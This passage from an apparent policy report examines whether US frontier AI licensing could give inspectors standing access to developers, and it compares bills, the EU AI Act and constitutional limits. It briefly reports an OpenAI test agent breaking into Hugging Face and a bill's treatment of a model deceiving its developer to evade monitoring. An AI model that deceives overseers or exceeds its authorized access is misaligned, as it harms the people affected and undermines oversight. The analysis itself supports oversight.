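Medical devices are better evidence that grandfathering can weaken standards. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full approval and only 20 on a review for substantial equivalence. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to either require full approval for the high-risk devices left over from 1976 or move them to a lower risk class. GAO found in 2009 that the FDA had not finished, and that it had cleared 228 submissions for high-risk devices through the shorter review in fiscal years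 2003 to 2007.

Some metal-on-metal hip replacements reached patients this way. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. The FDA did not require full approval for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016, 40 years after the law. The shorter review did not require a clinical trial, though a trial might not have lasted long enough to reveal the problem.

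Evidence from power plants is more mixed. American air pollution law in the 1970s set stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, which gave utilities a reason to keep the old ones running. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) found that utilities replaced their equipment more slowly, but could not show that this raised total emissions.

The government admitted both the weak banks of 1934 and the hip replacements under a lower standard than it eventually wanted. FDIC examiners returned to the banks within about a year, but the FDA did not review some devices for decades. Grandfathering seems to weaken standards most when nobody has to review the old firms or products by a fixed date.

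### What the Constitution allows

Existing firms have no general constitutional right to continue without a license. Frank Dent had practiced medicine in West Virginia for about five years when the state began to require a license. Doctors could qualify by holding a diploma from a reputable school, passing an examination or having practiced in the state for ten years. The licensing board rejected Dent's diploma, and a court fined him $50 for practicing anyway. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the requirements related to the work and a doctor could meet them through reasonable study.

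Due process still requires a rational purpose and a fair procedure. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), the Court held that an economic law is not invalid merely because it upsets settled expectations. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), it blocked a law that charged a company for the health care of miners who had worked for it decades earlier. The five justices in the majority disagreed about which part of the Constitution the law violated.

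Punishing past conduct is much harder to defend than regulating future conduct. The Constitution forbids criminal punishment for an act that was lawful at the time, and courts presume that civil laws do not apply to past conduct unless the legislature clearly says so. Congress could therefore require a company to hold a license from next January, even if that made its existing investments less valuable, but it could not punish the company criminally for operating without one last year. Inspectors could probably still read records the company made before the law passed, since the duty to produce them would arise only afterward.

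## What access have AI licensing proposals asked for since 2023?

The US Congress has the power to require frontier AI developers to hold a license, but it had not done so by early December 2026. Legislators, researchers and developers have made many licensing proposals since 2023. Some would require a developer to get approval before it trains or releases a model, while others would only require it to register and hire an auditor. Very few would let government inspectors enter a developer's offices whenever they chose. The most detailed bill of 2026 would give private assessors the broadest access, and it would license the assessors rather than the developers.

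### From a Senate hearing to an evaluation bill

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licenses of developers that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent experts to check models against those standards, but his plan did not include inspectors at OpenAI's offices.

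That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for a licensing law. Under it, an independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and could audit companies seeking licenses. The body would therefore have its best access when a company applied, as the NRC and the FAA do. But the framework did not specify how often auditors could return, what they could read, or what would happen to a license holder that turned them away.

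*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, described licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside a supervisor with powers to penalize violations. The paper proposed reserving licenses for the riskiest activities, such as releasing a frontier model or possibly training one.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, came closer to the NRC's resident inspector model by suggesting that regulators might sit permanently in developers' offices. The paper argued that regulators did not yet know enough to write detailed rules for frontier AI, so they should start with broad principles and watch closely how developers applied them. The NRC had a different reason for using resident inspectors. It already had detailed rules and wanted to see whether plants followed them.

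Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) took drug and aircraft approval as its model. A developer would need permission before a very large training run and again before release, and the regulator would decide based on safety experiments. The regulator would have a lot of leverage at those two points, but much less while a developer used its best model internally for months before asking to release it, unless the regulator could also inspect the company during that time.

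By 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal had moved from licensing to testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department program. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns during training) on request. Department staff would try to break the model's safeguards and give the developer a report on the risks. A developer that did not comply could not release its model, even as open-source software, and would owe at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

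A developer could not do business without giving the government's testers access to its model, which is most of what a license would achieve. It is not quite a license, because the Energy Department would not have to approve each model. The senators left licensing itself for later, requiring the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that recommended, among other things, licensing requirements, according to the copy of the bill on congress.wiki. MIRI, a research institute that wants much tighter control of AI, notes in its commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the department would have 360 days to send the plan and could consider nationalization.

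### Laws already passed

The European Union's AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models in Europe without a license or prior approval. But Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model if it cannot tell from the developer's documents whether the model complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger serious enough to affect the European market as a whole.

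The Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may ask for access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or by other technical means, including source code. Each request must give a legal basis, a purpose, reasons and a deadline. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

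Article 92 of the EU AI Act is closer to a demand for records than to standing access, because the Commission must state a reason each time and its evaluators have no right to enter the company's premises. The evaluators can learn a great deal about how a model behaves, but a bank examiner in their position would also expect to question staff and read managers' messages to one another about whether to release it.

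American states have passed laws too. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. They must describe how they use outside assessors but need not hire any. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with California's, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. The legal research institute LawAI classes both laws as transparency and incident-reporting requirements. Illinois's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, in 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

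### Access by invitation

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI security on June 2, 2026. It directed agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

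The administration seems right that the framework is legally voluntary, given the order's wording and the fact that a developer who declines breaks no law. An opponent could still describe it as licensing in practice, because a developer that wants federal contracts or the President's goodwill may find the invitation hard to decline. How voluntary the framework is in practice depends on how officials treat the first developer to decline.

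In September the developers offered access voluntarily. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer on a continuing basis. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. A promise like this can produce better access than a weak statute, since a willing company can show evaluators more than the law requires. But the access depends on the company's consent, which it can limit or withdraw.

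Later that month Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI signed an accord with Trump, along with the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely reliant on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him calling the agreement "morally binding". Because the accord is voluntary, a developer that refused its auditor access might suffer embarrassment but would not be fined.

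Critics had already objected to relying on such promises. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff of California called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and wanted a law to require them at every company.

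### The FRONTIER Act's registration

The bill with the most detail on access is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

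The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the duties grow with the developer:

- A frontier developer has trained such a model, or started to.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

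Section 4(k) looks like a license. Starting a year after the law passed, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without paying a fee and having a current disclosure statement on file with a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The company would renew the statement every year, listing its names, addresses, main owners and contacts.

The Administrative Procedure Act counts registrations as licenses, so section 4(k) may well formally create one. But the Under Secretary would have no stated power to reject a complete and truthful statement, or to cancel one because the developer had behaved badly. An AI developer would only have to identify itself and pay the fee, whereas a reactor owner has to satisfy the NRC that its plant is safe.

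The fee would not pay for inspectors either, since it covers only the cost of running the register. According to LawAI, an earlier draft would have given much of the Under Secretary's job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, and authorized $100 million a year for it. The FRONTIER Act authorizes no money. Its sponsors split the 269-page draft into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so the funding may be in another one.

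A developer that operated without a statement would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A company that barely met the spending threshold would be spending about $333 million a year on AI, so the fine would add roughly 1% to that. The bill also has a general penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating section 4, but a court would probably apply the amount specified for this violation. An injunction ordering the developer to comply, which the Attorney General could seek in court, is a more serious threat than the fine.

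### What the private assessors could see

Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it was following its own published safety plan. Under section 4(c), the auditor would get timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer could require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and could forbid notes or copies. It could not tie the auditor's pay to the result.

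A very large developer would also need an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. This assessor would judge whether the safety plan is good enough, a harder question than the auditor's. Its work would cover models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases.

Section 5(e) would require the developer to give the assessor, on request, unredacted records and access to staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for assessment and "ongoing monitoring". The developer could impose confidentiality rules only if it tailored them narrowly to protect trade secrets and business information. If the developer withheld something, the assessor would have to describe any material limit in its report. This reporting duty is a good one because an AI assessor could not lawfully leave out a company's refusal, as the FDA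 did in its list of findings at the Tianjin drug company.

The access is broad enough to resemble a bank examiner's, although the assessor could not question people under oath. The bill does not require the assessor to work at the developer's offices. The assessor would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months, and would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it.

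The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the developer had fixed a problem, or follow up on a serious incident. This is the closest the bill comes to giving the government standing access. The assessor would enter the developer's premises, but government staff would have no right to do so. The Under Secretary would read the assessor's report and could ask for the supporting materials.

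Developers would have to report critical safety incidents, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, directly to the government within 72 hours. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the risks of internal use every three months. The July bill also treats a model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring as a critical safety incident, if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The earlier draft did not include this, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

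### Grading a developer when the tests do not exist

Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor would have to decide whether a developer had reduced risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a developer had met this standard. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do not have to make a similar judgment about whether cheap electricity is worth the chance of a meltdown.

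Supporters see the lack of settled methods as a reason to use private assessors. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favor of the bill, responded to the suggestion that Congress simply fund CAISI to run the tests by pointing out that the tests do not exist yet. It argued that the science of testing has to develop quickly and that private organizations might develop it faster than a government office.

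The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) was less hopeful about the same problem when it reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. It warned that requirements such as outside audits depend on evaluation methods that do not exist, so a legislature should provide for the methods before it lists the duties. The same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act, under which the Under Secretary could license an assessor only after finding every part of its plan adequate. That would be difficult if nobody knew what an adequate test looked like.

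The tests may also fall further behind. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that it was getting harder to understand why models do what they do. An assessor with access to all of a developer's records could still be unable to explain a model's behavior.

The timetable allows for some of this. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the first one with spare capacity was licensed, so the duty would never begin if no organization qualified. The first regular report could arrive as much as six months after that year ended. Even if the Under Secretary licensed an assessor on the day the rules were due, that report might arrive about two years after the law passed.

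The developer would choose its assessor, as the Gujarat factories chose their auditors. But the Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's license if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the assessor had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give assessors a good reason to report problems in writing.

### When a developer says no

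A very large developer that refused its assessor access could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A year's refusal could therefore cost up to $365 million, which is about 7% of annual revenue for a company that just met the $5 billion threshold and less than 1% for one that earned $50 billion a year.

The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had joined the reporting system, would have to sue for the fine because the Under Secretary could not impose it. They could also seek an injunction, and an assessor could refer violations to them.

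The list of violations that carry this fine omits section 5(n), which requires the developer and the assessor to give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction, because that power covers the whole section. The Under Secretary would normally have the report already, so the omission matters mainly for the supporting materials, such as test results and internal documents. It may be a drafting error, and Congress could fix it by adding 5(n) to the list.

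A developer could also give the assessor access and then ignore its recommendations, because Section 5 does not expressly require the developer to carry them out. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them, and the assessor would have seven days to give an opinion on whether this was enough.

In an emergency, section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order could last up to about 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A developer would probably take these penalties much more seriously than the daily fine for keeping its assessor out.

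But refusing an assessor is not by itself grounds for an emergency order. The Secretary has to find, at least preliminarily, that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that withheld evidence would make this harder. The FDIC had the same problem at Washington Mutual, where it needed signs of trouble before it could examine the bank for them. Congress solved this problem in drug law by making obstruction itself grounds for blocking the drugs. Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

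### Bills that rely on the government's own staff

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their model before release and again after a substantial modification, with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. Gottheimer thinks private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

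The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, so the proposal would in effect require approval before release. However, if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, MeriTalk reported. This rule would protect developers from a slow regulator, a protection some European crypto firms lacked in July 2026, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model if an understaffed NSA didn't finish its review in time.

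The AI Kill Switch Act, which California Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of certain AI systems. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to comply. The department would rely on companies to report incidents, which they would have to do within 15 days. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

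Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill excludes both incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The breach began in an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model, so the reporting duty might not have covered it. An inspector who could enter the developer's offices would not have to wait for a reportable incident.

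On October 1, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released the proposal that most openly follows banking law, a framework for a National AI Charter Act. AI companies would need a public charter to operate. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, while a new authority, funded by charter fees, would approve smaller ones and oversee compliance. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government testing facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

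Charters would need reapproval every ten years. A national bank's charter has no expiry date, so Jayapal's version would give the government leverage every decade that the OCC lacks over banks. But if Congress had to vote on each large developer's charter, lobbying could decide the outcome instead of safety. The framework also goes far beyond safety, with rules on union representation, board seats and which other businesses an AI company may own. It does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which firms would need a charter.

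A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would go further. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, make companies suspend advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements, and permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions. Companies that violated it could be broken up, and their executives could face decades in prison, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. For a frontier developer, the suspension would work like a regulator refusing to license any company until the safety requirements were set.

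### After the midterm elections

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as transparency and outside audits. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and it would widen the duty to report incidents. It would also place extra disclosure and audit duties on developers whose AI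 systems largely build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The reported changes concern what developers disclose and what auditors check, and do not include a right of entry for government staff. Trahan released a summary on November 19 but had not released bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bipartisan bill the same day, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The sponsors promised safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. The bill's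 name suggests that federal evaluators would have a large role, but the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

Amodei published his own outline for legislation on November 30. It included independent testing, government authority to block unsafe models, and embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. That access is close to what the NRC's rule gives resident inspectors. Such a law would turn his company's September promise into a duty for its competitors as well. Whether the evaluators worked for the government or a private organization would greatly affect what they could do with what they saw.

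Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. In a release carried by Targeted News Service, he described it as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, so he could veto even a bill that both houses passed.

### The proposals compared

| | Does the developer need permission? | Who gets access | To what, and how often | After a refusal |
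|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023** | Yes, a license | Independent oversight body | Audits of companies seeking licenses | Left open |
| **AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025** | No, but it must take part in testing before release | Energy Department | Code, data and weights on request; safety tests | No release; at least $1 million a day |
| **EU AI Act, Article 92** | No | European Commission or its experts | The model and its source code, on a reasoned request | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
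| **Executive order, June 2026** | No | Federal agencies | Models, for up to 30 days before wider sharing | No penalty |
| **FRONTIER Act, July 2026** | Registration only | Private auditors and licensed private assessors | Records, staff and systems; yearly audits, and assessments at least every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| **AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026** | No | Homeland Security, through companies' reports | Incidents, within 15 days | Up to $2 million a day |
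| **White House accord, September 2026** | No | Internal and external auditors | Safety assessments | Nothing enforceable |
| **National AI Charter Act framework, October 2026** | Yes, a charter renewed every ten years | New federal authority | Tests of high-risk systems before release | No approval to release the system |
| **American AI Security Act, November 2026** | Review before release | NSA | The model, its training, tests and deployment plans, for 30 to 60 days | Generally no release |

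## Could a frontier AI license secure comparable access?

None of the main AI bills of 2026 would both license frontier developers and let government inspectors enter their offices at will. Jayapal's charter framework, which was not yet a bill, came closest. According to Broadband Breakfast, it provides for federal safety inspectors who could order an emergency shutdown.

A license that gave inspectors the access they have at a reactor would depend on five claims:

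- Congress can forbid companies to train or release frontier models without a license.
- It can make access for inspectors a condition of the license.
- Courts would let the inspectors in without a warrant.
- Developers would believe that refusing would cost them something.
- The law could cover developers that are already in business.

If courts rejected the claim about warrants, inspectors would still get access, but more slowly. The other four claims would hardly matter, however, if Congress could not require a license at all.

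### Does Congress need to pass a new law?

Frontier developers sell their models across the country, so Congress's power over interstate commerce almost certainly covers them. An agency acting under existing law would be in a weaker position, as an episode in June 2026 suggests.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In his letter, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

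Lutnick based the order on export-control law, but Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* gives reasons to doubt that this law authorized it. If the order covered the models themselves, and not just their weights or source code, it was the first of its kind. The department had also published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that a customer of Anthropic sued but dropped the case after the department withdrew the order. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

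Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect AI licensing to need a new statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts want an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic or political importance. The paper covers speech, administrative law and due process, but not searches. On the project's page, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), MIRI, which supervised the work, calls it a starting point and says it is outside its team's expertise.

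### Is a license to release a model a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it reaches anyone, and courts presume such orders violate the First Amendment. If a language model is speech, a company that needs permission to release one is much like a newspaper that needs permission to print.

Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models must pass strict scrutiny, meaning they must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. He reasons that people choose the text that goes into a model, and the Supreme Court protects that kind of editorial choice. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would produce very different results from one trained on MSNBC. People can't read a model's weights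 directly, but they also need software to view a digital photograph. Paradis would give less protection to the algorithms that run a model, because they mostly amount to instructions.

Paradis quotes three other scholars, who reply that weights "will almost never be the expression of any human being", since a machine produces them and people cannot understand them. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, although they would extend its protection to some algorithms.

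The older cases on whether code is speech do not settle this. In the 1990s the government required a license to export encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded a trial court that his source code was speech. The digital rights group EFF still relies on the principle that "code is speech" to oppose export controls on language models. But Mark and Scher point out that the Bernstein litigation left no binding precedent.

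Even if models are speech, a licensing law could survive a constitutional challenge if it included the right procedural safeguards. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to decide quickly and, if it wanted to stop a film, to go to court and prove that the film was not protected speech. Mark and Scher think AI approval would count as the same kind of administrative restraint, which courts allow if it has these safeguards.

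A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would let only the Commerce Department act against a dangerous model, and only by asking a federal judge to halt it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

The objection is much stronger against some parts of a license than others. An order not to publish a model's weights looks most like censorship. A limit on training looks less like it, and an inspector who reads security logs stops no one from speaking. A court could therefore strike down the restriction on release and leave the duty to admit inspectors in place, provided Congress wrote the law so that the duty could survive without the restriction.

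### What the courts had ruled by late 2026

No court had ruled on a license for frontier AI developers, because no such law existed. The closest free-speech case was xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law. He thought it probably regulated commercial speech, because the summary gives customers information about a product, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

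The company appealed. At a hearing on November 18 the Ninth Circuit's judges seemed skeptical of its argument and cited rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

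Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the court hearing the challenge to AB 2013 applied strict scrutiny. Such a ruling would probably encourage developers to challenge a duty to report to inspectors too. But AB 2013 requires companies to disclose information publicly, so a ruling against it would not automatically apply to confidential inspections.

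Musk is also fighting a Minnesota law that fines technology companies up to $500,000 each time they let someone use their service to create fake nude images. A judge refused to block the law because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026). Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects the appeal to clarify what an AI company must know before a state can hold it liable for its users' images. That question concerns outputs, as do most of the proposals that TechFreedom, in *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, expects courts to strike down, whereas an inspection law would not restrict what a model may output.

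Courts will also ask why the government acted. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from labeling the company a supply chain risk, writing that the move appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation" (Brown 2026, *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a separate suit, accepting its national security reasons for excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

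Those rulings concerned what the military buys. A regulator that revoked a developer's license after the company criticized the President would probably find it harder to win in court, because it would be closing a business rather than choosing a different supplier.

### Trade secrets and model weights

Demands for security records, test results and training logs would easily pass the *Nollan* and *Dolan* tests for permit conditions, but a demand to see what a developer pays its lobbyists would not.

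Developers have a better argument about property. They trained and sold models for years without a license, so they could cite *Horne*, the raisin case, and argue that permission to keep doing so is not a benefit. Congress could reply with a record showing that frontier models are more like dangerous pesticides than raisins. A court that doubted the danger would be more likely to side with the developers.

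Model weights need separate treatment because a stolen copy works as well as the original. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the government demand a copy of them. In June 2026 Anthropic's latest valuation was above $900 billion, according to Business Standard, and much of that must depend on rivals not having its models. If a government copy leaked, the developer's claim for compensation could be very large.

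Inspectors can avoid most of this risk by testing models on the developer's own computers and taking nothing away. After *Monsanto*, the statute should also specify who may see what inspectors learn. According to Transformer, xAI argues in the AB 2013 case that disclosing its trade secrets destroys its property, but that argument is weak against an inspector who keeps them secret.

### Would AI count as a closely regulated industry?

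A frontier AI license almost certainly could not secure comparable access under the law as it stood in December 2026. The state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the other rules that developers follow apply to nearly every employer.

One statute could probably change that. *Dewey* did not require a long history of regulation, and the inspection clause in *Burger* was only three years old. But that clause built on a long tradition of regulating junk shops, and frontier AI has no comparable history of regulation.

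Justice Brennan's bootstrapping objection would certainly come up again. Congress could answer it by giving inspectors rules to enforce, such as standards for protecting weights, tests during training, limits on what models may do unsupervised, and duties to keep records. Inspectors would then be checking compliance with rules that exist independently of the inspections. To satisfy the majority in *Patel*, the government would also have to show a clear and significant risk to the public, and the July breach of Hugging Face would help show that.

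The *Burger* test then has three conditions:

- **A substantial interest.** The government should meet this easily if Congress has documented the danger.
- **A need to inspect without a warrant.** Surprise is a weaker argument than it looks, because the law could require developers to keep logs that nobody can alter. A better argument is that training runs last for months. A warrant normally covers one inspection, so a judge would have to keep renewing it for an evaluator who works at the developer every day.
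- **A certain and regular program.** Resident inspectors do well here, since a developer that sees them every morning cannot be surprised by them. The law still has to limit what they may look at.

The most serious problem is that much of the evidence at an AI developer is in code and in researchers' messages to one another. In the four industries that the Supreme Court has recognized as closely regulated, inspectors mainly looked at bottles, guns, mines and car parts. If some of the code or messages count as expression, courts will protect them more strongly. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), a case about the search of a newspaper's office, the Court told judges to apply the warrant rules with "scrupulous exactitude" when the First Amendment may protect what the police want to seize. A court might well allow warrantless checks of a data center's security but not of a research team's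 chat messages.

The fallback would be only slightly slower. If an agency published a plan to inspect each of five licensed developers four times a year, it would need at most 20 administrative warrants a year, even if every developer refused every inspection. A judge could approve each warrant by checking the published plan. Congress could instead let a developer take its objection to a judge within days and face penalties only if it lost, which is what *Patel* requires outside closely regulated industries.

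An agency may not need a warrant to test a model before release. In *See*, the Court did not question licensing programs that require inspection before a product is sold, and a developer could submit its model to the agency as part of a license application. But these tests would not show how the developer uses its best models before it applies.

### Does it matter if the assessor is private?

The Fourth Amendment would probably apply to a law that relies on private assessors, even though it restricts only the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), private railroads tested their workers for drugs and alcohol under federal rules. The Court treated the tests as government searches, partly because the government had encouraged them and wanted the results.

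The FRONTIER Act's assessors would be in a similar position, since the government would license them and receive their reports. The June draft of the bill would have given its licensed auditors full access to company records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July version limits access to what is "reasonably necessary", which is a little easier to defend under *Burger*.

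Financial audits are a good counterexample. Federal law has required listed companies to hire outside accountants since the 1930s, and the accountants do not need warrants. AI assessors would resemble these accountants more if they worked under contract and checked published claims than if they watched staff at work and reported to the government.

A law that let a private assessor block a release by itself would invite a legal challenge, because courts are suspicious of laws that hand government power to private parties. Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor only reports, and officials decide whether to act.

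### Would a government punish its own champions?

In September 2026, President Trump dismissed AI developers' own calls for regulation, writing that regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). His administration also relies on these companies for military and intelligence work. For both reasons, it is unlikely to revoke a leading developer's license for turning away an inspector.

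The June order to Anthropic shows that a narrower penalty can still be credible. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but obeyed it the same day, and by Monday its technical staff were meeting Commerce officials. On June 26 the Commerce Department let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the department lifted the controls in under three weeks, after what Lutnick described as work to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

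The government thus got a close look at a model without having a right to inspect it, because it controlled something the developer wanted back. It is less clear what would have happened if Anthropic had refused for six months.

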